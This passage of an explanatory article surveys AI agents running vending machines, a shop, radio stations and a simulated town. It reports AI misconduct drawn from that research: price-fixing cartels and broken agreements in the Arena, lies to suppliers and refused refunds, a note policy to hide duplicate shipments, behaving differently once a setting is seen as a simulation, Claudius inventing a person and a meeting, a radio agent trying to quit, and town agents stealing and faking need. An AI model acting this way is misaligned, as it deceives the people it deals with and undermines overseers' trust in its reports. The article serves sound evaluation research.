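Running a vending machine is one of the few jobs that agents have done both in simulated, compressed time and in real time. Andon Labs published a simulated version in February 2025, and by that spring an agent was running a real machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office. A harder simulation, more machines and a shop followed. The job is roughly the same in both settings, so agents' failures in one can be compared with those in the other.

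### The first Vending-Bench

The agent in the original Vending-Bench starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for a machine with twelve slots. It looks up products on the web, emails wholesalers, waits a few days for each delivery and sets prices. If it emails a real wholesaler, GPT-4o writes the reply, using information about that company from the web. The software uses an equation to simulate customer purchases, and GPT-4o supplies each product's normal price, normal level of sales and price elasticity, which measures how sharply sales fall when the price goes up. The software then adjusts each day's sales for the weekday, season, weather and variety in the machine, and adds random noise.

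The agent can't touch the machine, so it sends written instructions to a sub-agent, which restocks the slots, collects the cash and changes prices as a human helper would. The agent's context window holds 30,000 tokens, but the agent can also keep unlimited notes in a scratchpad, a table of named entries and a searchable database. Models did not always use these well. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote long daily summaries in its scratchpad but never reread any of them.

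Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. Each run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's final net worth, counting cash and the wholesale value of unsold stock. For comparison, one person who had never seen the task played the agent's part through a chat window for five hours and completed 67 simulated days.

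| Player | Mean net worth | Lowest net worth | Share of run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 73% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 13% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 56% |
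| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 16% |

Sonnet averaged more than twice the person's score, but it increased its net worth in only three of its five runs and sold nothing in one. The person played only once, so the table doesn't show how much human results vary. All of these models are long out of date, and their scores matter less now than how their runs failed.

### From a delivery email to the FBI

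A derailment is a breakdown in which an agent stops pursuing its task and does not recover without help. In Vending-Bench, derailments usually began when the agent misread a delivery date. The supplier's confirmation email gave the day the goods should arrive, and first thing that morning the agent told its sub-agent to stock the machine. Sometimes the goods arrived later in the day, so the sub-agent reported that they weren't there. The agents tended to treat this error as an emergency, whereas a person would have checked again in the evening.

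Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent believed that its orders had arrived but could not stock them. It also misremembered the rules, thinking that ten days without sales would end the run, when the actual condition was ten days of unpaid fees. By message 190 it was searching for emergency contacts at the vending machine company, which had no support team. At message 245 it sent a notice that the business was closing.

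The simulation has no procedure for closing a business, so it kept charging the account the $2 fee. The agent treated the closure as real and concluded that someone was stealing from it. At message 359, it addressed a report to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center about an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime".

Whenever a model replied without using a tool, the harness sent it the same short reminder to continue its mission. At message 391 the agent answered that the business was dead and that any further message would get the same response. Its later replies included a fake entry in a federal crime database and a notice in the name of the laws of physics. By its own count, it still had $476 of its original $500.

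Each step made some sense given the one before, but the agent never checked its mistaken belief about the delivery. The simulation's design also made recovery harder. Only tool use advances the clock, and news of sales and incoming mail arrives in the morning. An agent that only writes text therefore never reaches the next morning and receives no new information that could correct it. Almost two thirds of this run's 1,076 messages came after the agent announced its final response.

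Other models reacted differently to the same kind of misreading. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent looked for someone to resolve a delivery problem that didn't exist, then began typing tool names as ordinary text and called no tools for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, before the goods came, and accused the supplier of keeping its money. It wrote to the supplier every day, shortening its deadline from 30 days to one second, and eventually demanded $30,926.50 over a $272.50 order. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting balance.

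At least one agent recovered from a breakdown. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245 and spent hundreds of messages complaining about its existence. More than 800 messages later, it reread an old email and inferred from its date that the goods had arrived. It then restocked the machine and made some sales. If the run had been stopped at message 1,000, the breakdown would have looked permanent.

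### Was the context window to blame?

Backlund and Petersson found almost no correlation (0.167) across nine models between the average day on which an agent's history filled its 30,000-token memory and the average day on which it stopped selling. Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory was full, while Haiku stopped 24 days before its memory filled up. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with a larger memory did worse than agents with a smaller one.

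The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because most of the result comes from one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 and did not fill its memory until day 111. Its mean and lowest scores are identical, which suggests its figures come from a single run. The correlation among the other eight models is 0.81.

That higher figure doesn't show that a full memory stops sales either. Both dates are counted in simulated days, and a model that does little each day will fill its memory late and also have more days to sell, so a difference in pace could produce the whole correlation.

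The growing amount of text agents have to read cannot alone explain why they fail, because the text stops growing once the memory is full, and several models kept selling well beyond that point. Forgetting is harder to rule out. Each new message then pushes out an old one, and seven of the nine models stopped selling after this had begun, three of them within a week. Nobody checked whether those agents had just lost a fact they needed.

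The message logs are better evidence than the correlation. Sonnet took 51 days on average to fill its memory, but its shortest run was in serious trouble before day 18. The agent had received the delivery email and misunderstood what the date meant, so it could have made the same mistake in a week-long run.

### Vending-Bench 2 and the scores of 2026

The second version fixes the length at one simulated year. Its instructions make clear that only the money in the bank at the end counts toward the score, so unsold stock no longer adds to it. Andon Labs also added the scripted disruptions and better tools for notes and reminders. Because of these changes, scores from the two versions can't be compared directly.

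Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $8,018 and led GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro when it came out, as Futurism reported. Opus 4.7 then reached $10,937, and Opus 5 reached $11,182 in July 2026. By September GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515. A line fitted through the record scores rises by $822 a month. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, four times Astra's score, though this figure doesn't come from a person playing through the year.

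In the original benchmark, the leading models used their tools much less after about day 120. The leading models in the new benchmark use tools at a steady rate all year and work hard to find low prices by negotiating or switching suppliers. Breakdowns like the one that ended with the FBI seem to have become rare among them, even though the run is longer and the suppliers are worse.

Newer models did not always do better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 earned much less than its predecessors. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 in one run for a supplier's "membership". It often left its machine nearly empty. It also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and kept a dozen overlapping notes, with names such as biz_state and BUSINESS_STATE.

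Memory may have been part of the problem. Opus 4.8 did much better when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort from the maximum to the next setting. At the maximum it wrote about five times as many reasoning tokens, so its context filled up sooner and the harness compacted it more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that the agent forgot more as a result. That would fit the damage Zhang and colleagues measured from repeated rewriting, but the effort setting also changes how a model reasons. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, tested less than two weeks later, scored about the same at every effort setting and stayed below Opus 4.7.

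Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports the most recent results, from 24 September, which predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235, each over six runs. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, and Fable 5.1 earned $5,422. Grok 4.3, an older model, had finished the year with $35.

Small gaps between models mean little with so few runs. Opus 5 leads Opus 4.7 by $245 on the leaderboard, but its result is uncertain by $2,094 either way. More runs would settle such cases, but a simulated year costs $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra. It costs $104 with GPT-6 Sol, so repeat runs are becoming affordable for some of the best models.

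### Eleven broken agreements

Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents at the same location, each with its own machine. They can email one another, trade goods and send money, but each is scored on its own balance. In July 2026 Andon Labs ran six of these games with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The agents knew their rivals were AIs but saw only human pseudonyms. They could send complaints to a management address, but they received only automatic replies and no one intervened.

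According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, GPT-5.6 Sol once proposed a minimum price of $2.15 a bottle for drinks that cost the sellers $1.50. Once the others had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day Opus 5 also cut its price to $2.14. GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to management and asked for Opus 5 to be fined or disqualified.

Opus 5 behaved worse overall. It proposed or joined price cartels in all six games and broke 11 agreements, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. It sold goods wholesale to its rivals at a discount if they charged retail prices that suited it, and threatened a price war if they refused. It also planned to install a second machine, although its job was to run one. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 recognized that fixing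 prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later moved towards similar arrangements. It paid customers $8.54 in refunds across the six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still made more money.

Opus 5 planned some of its breaches while it was still negotiating the agreements, so better memory would not have prevented them. Planning them required keeping track of what it had promised, to whom, and which products were worth undercutting. Its solo score, the highest at the time, also suggests that it was in control of its business. It would have been a failure of coherence if the agent had broken an agreement because it had forgotten it, for instance after a summary dropped the terms.

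Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs now counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. Opus 5.5 told such a lie on day 200 of a solo run. It multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that a previous distributor had charged roughly those amounts for months. It had dealt with that distributor for about three weeks.

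Competitive scores depend on the rivals as well as the model, so they belong in a separate column from the solo scores. The July balances come from the Japanese site TechFeed, and the September ones from Andon Labs.

| Model | Solo year | Arena | Arena round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 | July |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 | July |
| Kimi K3 | — | about $3,200 | July |
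| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | September |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | September |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | September |

Press reports have confused the solo and competitive results. Opus 5 made $11,182 in the solo test, but TechRepublic gives that figure as its result against rivals. In competition, Opus 5 finished behind GPT-5.6 Sol, which had made less in the solo test.

Models turn up in every combination of coherence and conduct, as expected if the two are separate. GPT-6 Astra has the highest solo score and never lied, according to Andon Labs. GPT-6 Sol came close to that score, but it lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not been charged for. Opus 4.8 earned little and showed none of the deception of earlier Claude models, but it joined in price fixing. Fable 5 also earned less than Opus 4.7 and was the only model to start a cartel in its five arena games. In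 other business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in ten.

A model's conduct can improve in one respect but not another. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times in the September games and never took part, but it continued to lie to suppliers and refuse refunds.

Some of this misconduct shows up early. Opus 5.5 sent another supplier invented prices on day 6, so a test of one simulated week could have caught it. A longer run can show whether such behaviour becomes a habit. Grok 4.7 added a policy to its notes to hide duplicate shipments from suppliers, so whenever it later read the note, it would find dishonesty listed as normal procedure.

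The instructions for the solo year tell the agent that it will be judged "solely" on its bank balance, and the models often identify their setting as a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8 turned down some unethical offers, apparently to avoid a penalty in the game. Such an agent might behave better with real customers, or only with customers it believes to be real. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs argues that people can usually tell a game from real life, but that nobody has shown that current models can. His team regards the benchmark more as a source of individual observations than as a firm basis for ranking models by reliability.

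Nearly all of this evidence comes from Andon Labs, which wrote the simulation, ran the models, picked the excerpts and published the results. The press reports retell its posts. Andon Labs has repeatedly published unflattering findings about the models of Anthropic, its partner in the office project, which counts in its favour. Differently designed tests can still produce different results. TechFeed notes that days before the arena results became news, Anthropic had announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models.

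### Claudius in the office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first real test, which lasted about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with stackable baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it under the name Claudius. Its instructions were close to those in the simulation, with wholesalers to contact and a balance to keep above zero. But the customers were Anthropic employees, who could message Claudius on Slack.

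Customers talked Claudius into losses. According to Anthropic's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Claudius handed out numerous discount codes and let people reduce prices afterwards based on them. It gave away a bag of chips and a tungsten cube for free. Its net worth fell most steeply when it bought a large batch of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. The original Vending-Bench could not have produced the discount failures because it simulated customers with an equation, so there was nobody to ask for a discount.

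Around 1 April 2025, Claudius also began to act as if it were a person. On 31 March it described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee called Sarah, who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next day it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't do that, it sent several emails to Anthropic's security staff.

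Claudius then noticed that it was April Fools' Day. Its notes recorded a meeting with the security team, which never took place, in which it was told that someone had modified it to believe it was human as a joke. Claudius gave the staff this explanation and went back to running the shop. Anthropic could not say for certain why the episode began or how the agent recovered.

Like Sonnet's shortest run in the simulation, the episode began with something false that the agent then elaborated. But the simulated agent received only the same reminder for hundreds of messages, whereas people contradicted Claudius and the date suggested an explanation it could use. Claudius was back at work within about two days. The explanation, which seems to have ended the episode, was also invented, and it went into the agent's notes. One episode is not enough to tell whether Claudius became more likely to break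 down as the weeks went by.

Claudius did better in the second phase. Anthropic reports that the shop lost money over time in the first phase. Changes for the second included a newer model, revised instructions, additional tools and another agent to manage Claudius as chief executive. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that these changes were introduced together, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of them.

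It can't be credited to experience either. The model and much of the harness changed under the name Claudius, so the sequence of phases shows little about what months of running do to an agent. The customers may have changed too, since they may have tired by the twentieth week of tricks they found funny in the first. To isolate the effect of age, Andon Labs would have to run a fresh copy beside the old one, with the same model, tools and customers, and give only the old one its accumulated notes.

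A vending business can fail even with a manager agent. In the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, one agent ran a large kiosk with a starting balance of $1,000 and another acted as its chief executive. They bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live betta fish, and the business failed.

By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, and more than $14,000 in sales, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers. Andon Labs' staff helped with ordering and restocking on request, for a fee. People who work with language models are probably better than most at fooling them and more inclined to try, so customers in these offices may exploit an agent more often than customers elsewhere would.

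The main failure in the office was that people talked an agent into giving its stock away, which couldn't happen in the early simulation because nobody there could do that. The main failure in the simulation was that agents held mistaken beliefs that nobody corrected. In the office, people would tell an agent when it was wrong, so the simulation is closer in this respect to a deployed agent that nobody is watching.

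### Andon Market

In April 2026 Andon Labs moved from vending machines to a shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. It sells snacks, candles and books. Luna, an agent built on one of Anthropic's Claude models, runs the shop. Luna has a corporate credit card, a $100,000 budget and two human employees, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026).

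The founders say they expect AI-run businesses to come anyway, and want to be early so that they can monitor every interaction and find out how much autonomy an agent can responsibly have. They say they are not trying to build a chain of shops. Petersson has said that the parts that don't work are informative too. A shop manager's decisions affect the pay and working hours of real people, which the vending machine experiments did not test.

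The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. If the rent came out of Luna's budget, it alone would use up the $100,000 in just over 13 months. Over three years, a slow-selling product or a bad hire has more time to affect the business than it did in a month-long trial. When Observer described the shop in May 2026, it had been open for about as long as the first phase of Project Vend lasted, and nearly all of the lease remained.

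## Radio stations run by agents for five months

Andon Labs' four radio stations had been on the air day and night for about four months when Andon Market opened. Their broadcasts, which are dated, record how an agent's habits form when it runs continuously.

All four agents started with the same prompt, which included the instruction to "develop your own radio personality and turn a profit" and the line "As far as you know, you will broadcast forever." Each agent got $20, enough to buy a few songs, and then had to find more money itself. The Gemini agent sold a startup a month of advertising for $45. The agents buy the music, plan the shows, talk between songs, reply to listeners, search the web for material and keep the accounts.

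For the first months, the harness was a simple loop in which the agent picked a song, queued it, wrote some commentary, checked the social network X and started again. Almost nobody was listening, so most of what entered an agent's context was probably text it had written itself.

Andon Labs wrote on 13 May 2026 that the agents had been running for half a year. The Gemini station's dates begin on 10 December, which makes it 154 days, or about five months. None of the stations is known to have kept one model throughout:

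| Station | Earlier models | Model in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Backlink Broadcast | Gemini 3 Pro (10–17 December), Gemini 3 Flash (17 December–28 April) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (from 30 April) |
| Thinking Frequencies | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Grok and Roll Radio | an earlier Grok model | Grok 4.3 |
| OpenAIR | — | GPT-5.5 |

### "Stay in the manifest"

Andon Labs thought the Gemini agent was arguably the best of the four DJs in its first week. It introduced "Here Comes the Sun" by telling listeners that George Harrison had written the song in Eric Clapton's garden while skipping a meeting.

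After 96 hours the agent was running short of things to say. It began describing mass tragedies from history and following each with a pop song that made a grim joke of it. After describing the 1970 Bhola cyclone, which killed an estimated 500,000 people, it played "Timber" by Pitbull and Kesha. Its reasoning shows that it chose the song for the line "it's going down". Gemini 3 Pro was still running the station then, so a change of model did not cause the change of subject.

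Gemini 3 Flash took over on 17 December, and phrases such as "structural recalibration" and "sound hierarchy" began to appear. The agent first used the catchphrase "Stay in the manifest" on 6 January, 27 days after the launch, so a three-week trial would have ended before anyone heard it. The agent was saying it 80 times a day by 10 January and 229 times a day by 14 January.

These counts are hard to interpret without knowing how often the agent spoke. If it spoke every five minutes, as assumed earlier, it would have made 288 announcements a day, and the share containing the phrase would have risen from 28% to 80% in four days. That growth could not have continued for long, because most announcements would already have contained the phrase.

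By February the agent was broadcasting from a template. It rotated through eight show names tied to the time of day, such as "The System Pulse" at 4 a.m. and "The Operational Manifest" at 5 a.m., and used the same paragraph structure, jargon and sign-off each time. About 99% of its sessions followed this template for 84 days. Counted from the start of February, that period runs to the end of April, when Andon Labs replaced the model.

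Andon Labs picked out the catchphrase after it had come to dominate the station's broadcasts. A phrase that the agent used for three days in December and then dropped would have had little chance of appearing in the post. The figures therefore show how fast one habit spread, but not what share of new phrases become habits.

### Claude's protests and GPT's restraint

The Claude station's vocabulary became more political. While the station ran on Haiku 4.5, its agent talked a lot about unions, strikes and work-life balance. After federal immigration agents killed Renee Good in Minneapolis in January, the station's agent described tear gas and protesters on air and talked about accountability and community power. It then introduced Katy Perry's "Roar" as a song about refusing to be silent.

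The activist tone continued after the news story had left the agent's context, so something else must have sustained it. The obvious candidate is the agent's own broadcasts, which were full of the same words. But the agent could also search the web, and after talking about protests it may have looked for more of them, finding fresh news that reinforced the tone. The model may also tend toward this tone when it has hours of airtime to fill.

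The agent eventually applied these ideas to itself. It decided that working around the clock was inhumane and tried to quit, and Andon Labs struggled to keep the station on air. Months of monotony may not have caused this. The starting prompt already included the statement that the agent would broadcast forever, so a model inclined to object to long working hours could have done so on the first day.

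The GPT station stayed steady. Shimabukuro (2026), in an article written with ChatGPT's help, calls it comparatively restrained. Its agent had the same prompt, starting money and loop as the others, so those conditions alone were not enough to make a station break down. Because Andon Labs ran only one station per model, it is unknown whether GPT would stay as steady in a second run.

### How a phrase takes over

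A language model continues the text in its context. If the last fifty announcements there all end with the same sign-off, the most likely ending for the next one is that sign-off. When the agent repeats it, the context contains fifty-one examples for the model to follow in the next announcement.

*Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) describes this effect in plain text generation. Once a model has seen "I love oranges", it gives "oranges" a higher probability the next time it reaches "I love". The paper found that the more often a sentence has been repeated in the context, the more likely the model is to produce it again. It analysed models that always choose the most probable text. Commercial models usually pick words with some randomness, which makes exact loops less likely, but they can still easily overuse a phrase.

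More recent evidence comes from speech models that can listen and talk at the same time. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) studied runs in which one such model, PersonaPlex, got stuck repeating itself. The researchers traced back the word that dominated each breakdown and found that its use had begun to rise before the breakdown started. This finding has the same weakness as the catchphrase counts, because a word chosen because it took over will tend to look as if its use had been growing.

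Their next test avoids the problem because they chose a word in advance and controlled how often it appeared in the context. They inserted "purple", which had not come up before, and counted how often the model said it over the next 20 seconds. Both models they tested said the word more often when it was inserted more often, so the repetition in the context was the cause. But the effect they measured lasted seconds, in models holding a conversation, and a radio agent's habit has to last for weeks.

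A small calculation shows how a short-lived effect like this could fill a station. Suppose an agent sees only its previous 100 announcements and writes the next 100 in their style. Let k be the strength of its tendency to copy a phrase:

share of the next 100 with the phrase = k × share of the last 100 with the phrase, up to a maximum of 100%

If k is 2, a phrase that appears once in 100 announcements appears in 2 of the next 100, then in 4, and after seven rounds in all of them. At one announcement every five minutes, this takes about two and a half days. If k is 1.1, the phrase needs 49 rounds, or 17 days, to reach every announcement. If k is below 1, the phrase dies out. A small difference in how strongly two models copy themselves can therefore determine whether a station ends up with a catchphrase.

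The calculation also fits the long quiet period before 6 January. A phrase can't spread until the agent has said it once, and it may take weeks for the agent to produce one that it copies strongly enough. After that, the phrase spreads quickly. Real agents are more complicated than the calculation assumes, and nobody has measured k for any of the stations.

The repetition probably has other causes besides copying. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) argues that several distinct mechanisms can sustain repetition. It cites earlier findings that models fall back on repetition when they are uncertain what to write next, smaller models more so than larger ones. An agent with no listeners and nothing to report at 4 a.m. might well be uncertain what to say. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which were running the two stations when the catchphrase and the attempt to quit appeared, are also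 the cheaper, lighter models in their families.

The agents' surroundings were repetitive too. With $20 they could afford only a few songs, so they had to introduce the same ones again and again. They also wrote their own programme schedules. If "The System Pulse" is scheduled for 4 a.m., the agent will see that name every night, even if the harness has cleared every earlier broadcast from its context. The schedule would then act as persistent memory, and a habit stored there is harder to lose than one that is only in the agent's recent context.

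### What a new model inherits

When Andon Labs replaces a station's model, the new model takes over the old one's history and has to continue a broadcast that another model began.

On Grok's station, an earlier Grok model had come to speak in strings of stock phrases that mixed notes about its own schedule with the time, the weather and jokes about UFOs. It reported 56 degrees and clear skies about every three minutes. Grok 4.3 took over a history full of such phrases. In May, listeners heard it announce over and over that the queues were clear and that it was time to "dive into All Blues by Miles Davis". The voice and intonation changed slightly each time. One listener reported the loop, and another was still hearing it five hours later.

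In *We let AIs run radio stations*, a thread on the discussion site Hacker News, Petersson (posting as lukaspetersson) answered that the station was broken because Grok 4.3 was "not doing so well". That may be right, but Grok 4.3 did not get a fair start, because it had to continue from some of the worst radio of the four stations. The line it got stuck repeating, about a jazz tune, was new. Grok 4.3 may have inherited the old model's way of talking, but it might also have got stuck without that influence.

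Other replacements did change how a station sounded. Gemini 3 Flash inherited a week of mostly natural, friendly broadcasts from Gemini 3 Pro but still drifted into jargon. The Decoder describes the Claude station as apparently more stable since Opus 4.7 replaced Haiku, even though Opus inherited a history of protest and resignation. Gemini's long run of template broadcasts seems to have ended when Flash stopped running the station.

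These cases are consistent if models differ in how strongly they copy. In the calculation above, changing the model changes k but not the share of past announcements that contain the phrase. If every announcement in the history has the catchphrase, a model with a k of 1 or more will keep using it indefinitely. A model with a k of 0.5 will use it in half of the next 100 announcements, a quarter of the 100 after that, and fewer than one in 100 by the seventh round. An old habit could therefore survive one change of model but fade within days of another.

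Andon Labs could easily test this with a saved state, a stored copy of the station's memory and history. It could start Grok 4.3 several times from the old station's saved state and several times without it. If only the stations with the old history got stuck, the history would be the cause. If all of them got stuck, Petersson's explanation would be better.

### A new harness and an audience

Andon Labs came to think that the simple loop was part of the reason the stations earned so little. The company moved all four stations onto the harness that runs its shop, café and vending machines, which lets the agents send emails, manage longer tasks and work on the business between broadcasts. The Grok station got stuck on "All Blues" after this change, so the old loop can't have caused all of the repetition.

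The post in May also brought in thousands of listeners. Shimabukuro summarizes a follow-up that Andon Labs published on 7 July, with results since the public launch on 14 May:

| Station's model family | Listening hours | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 11,200 | $2,662 |
| Gemini | 9,700 | $1,948 |
| GPT | 4,300 | $586 |
| Grok | 2,400 | $505 |

The steadiest station came third in popularity. The Claude agent often acknowledged individual listeners and developed a warmer style, while the GPT agent engaged with them less. Popularity is a poor measure of whether an agent is working properly. In May, some people seem to have kept listening to the Grok station because it was stuck, and its average session still lasted more than five minutes.

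Listeners also gave the agents something to react to besides their own words. One listener heard the Grok agent thank a donor who had asked for more variety and then choose a tune by Bill Evans. This was a small change, since Evans is also the pianist on "All Blues". But listeners could also start new habits. After someone paid the Grok agent one dollar, it treated them as a major sponsor and mentioned them 131 times. Others talked the Gemini agent into switching languages and, in one case, into playing a Nazi marching song, for which it later apologized.

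With the new tools, the agents could write software, buy advertisements and email potential sponsors, but according to Shimabukuro they mostly kept buying songs, talking and reacting to listeners. They tended to spend what they earned on more songs. The old loop had them do much the same hundreds of times a day, so they may have been continuing a routine recorded in their histories. But most models would probably also behave this way if told to run a radio station. Starting a new station on the new harness with no history would help to distinguish these explanations.

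The Grok station later got so bad that Andon Labs paused it. The harness, the audience and at least one of the models changed within a few months, so the July results can't show which change, if any, helped the other stations.

The lack of repeats is a bigger problem for any claim about the models' characters. A commenter in the Hacker News thread objected that, with one run per set-up, each station's personality could be the result of a random walk through topics. If so, a second Gemini station might have settled on another catchphrase, or become the one that tried to quit. The self-copying mechanism strengthens the objection, because it can turn a chance remark into a lasting habit. Another commenter asked whether two separate Claude stations would develop similar personalities, which is impossible to tell from four stations that each ran a different model.

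## A fifteen-day simulated town

In Emergence World, a simulated town that the New York startup Emergence AI presented in May 2026, ten agents live together and read one another's words, whereas each radio agent mostly read its own. Akkil and colleagues ran five copies of the town for 15 days. In four of them, a single model ran all ten agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. In the fifth, Gemini and Grok ran three agents each, and Claude and GPT-5-mini ran two each. The mixed town let the researchers compare how a model behaves among copies of itself with how it behaves among other models.

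### Energy, credits and votes

The same ten characters live in every town, each with a written role. Kade is a risk researcher, for example, and Flora a resource strategist. The agents can use more than 120 tools and visit over 40 places. Many tools work only in one place, so an agent has to go to the town hall to vote.

Each agent has three memory systems. The software keeps a timestamped record of events, which the agent can search. The agent writes diary entries that summarize its recent experience. A separate store holds its relationships, with labels such as rival or best friend and a level of trust. The agent can also add core beliefs to a list called its soul, which the prompt ranks above everything else.

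Agents constantly lose energy and die when it reaches zero. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three and can earn more by pitching its achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. Agents can also give each other credits or steal them.

Any agent can propose a law. If 70% vote for it, an administrator agent outside the town carries it out, which can mean amending the constitution, adding a tool or deleting a resident.

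The prompt and the tool descriptions state that punching, stealing and arson are crimes, but they also encourage some of these acts. Agents have a need called influence that they must keep up, and the prompt lists punching and intimidating others among the ways to do so. The description of Anchor's role as conflict mediator recommends "physical confrontations". It is unclear whether lying is against the rules, because Akkil and colleagues list deception among the prohibited acts, but none of the prompts or constitutional articles they reprint forbids it.

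### Five outcomes

Crimes in the table are successful punches, thefts and arson attacks. The proposal counts for Gemini and GPT-5-mini come from Gizmodo.

| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Proposals | New constitutional articles | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 58 | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 26 | 12 | 5 |
| Grok | 0, after about 4 days | 183 | — | 0 | 4 |
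| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 or 237 | — | 15 | 12 |

The company's announcement gives a total of 352 crimes for the mixed town, but the paper's list of violations by agent adds up to 237. Neither document explains the difference.

The Grok town turned violent within hours. Blackbox punched Anchor, who punched back in the same minute, and five agents had committed violations by the end of the first day. The crimes included more than 100 assaults, dozens of attempted thefts and six arson attacks, according to Antena 3's *Un experiment șocant arată cum agenții AI se îndrăgostesc*. The GPT-5-mini agents hardly harmed anyone, but they were not competent enough to keep themselves alive.

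Crime in the Gemini town rose at a nearly constant rate until the end. In the mixed town it rose steeply and then levelled off, which Akkil and colleagues suggest may reflect saturation or growing restraint. They also write in their announcement that the count flattened when seven of the ten agents died, which suggests a simpler cause. Mira, a Gemini agent responsible for 102 of the 237 listed violations, was among the dead. It had cast the deciding vote for its own removal, which it described in its diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence".

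The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% were in favour, although the prompt tells agents not to vote for everything. The company calls this a rubber-stamp dynamic. But the voting rules may exaggerate the agreement. A proposal needs seven votes out of ten, and the proposer's counts automatically, so it passes as soon as six others have voted for it. The Claude town averaged 5.7 votes per proposal, which suggests that voting often closed before everyone had voted. Up to three agents could have opposed a law without lowering the 98% figure if it passed before they voted.

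### Eighteen false claims of need

Fortune (2026) described the Claude town as the most socially stable. The town also had the most confirmed deceptions. In a typical deception, an agent told several neighbours that it had no credits left and would shut down unless they sent it one, when the credit ledger showed it still had some.

To find such cases, Akkil and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash read every logged action in batches of 50. It flagged 81 as deceptive. The researchers checked each flag against the ledger and other records. They confirmed 39, found that 14 were false alarms, and could neither confirm nor refute 17. The remaining 11 came from the Claude town, where agents had spread false claims as part of two declared experiments on how their neighbours would respond.

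Some of the false alarms were true accusations. A Gemini agent complained that Anvil had stolen five credits and committed arson, and the logs show that Anvil had done both. The classifier received only one batch at a time, so it often could not verify such accusations. It also flagged offers to pay for votes as lies, though the offers contained no false statements. Agents made about 25 such offers in the Grok town alone, but the audit found only two completed vote trades across all five towns, one of which ended in a refund.

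Even one of the confirmed falsehoods may be an honest mistake. Agents in the mixed town voted to create a new resident called Lux, and the town hall marked the proposal as implemented. The survivors spent several days preparing a welcome, but Lux never appeared. The audit, which treats misinformation separately from the 39 deceptions, lists Lux as a fabricated agent. An agent that trusted the town hall's record would have had good reason to believe that Lux existed.

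The confirmed counts don't show that Claude agents lie more than other agents. A lie sent to five neighbours counts five times, and the Claude town's 29 flags come from only about six episodes. That town also had ten living agents throughout. Its 18 confirmed cases average 1.2 a day, compared with about one a day in the Grok town before all its agents died.

The classifier flagged nothing in the Claude town on the first nine dates in the log, 29 March to 6 April. All 29 flags came later, so a one-week run would have shown no crimes or lies. The flags may have started because credits became scarcer or because agents learned that appeals for help worked, but nobody has tested either explanation.

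### Grok agents among strangers

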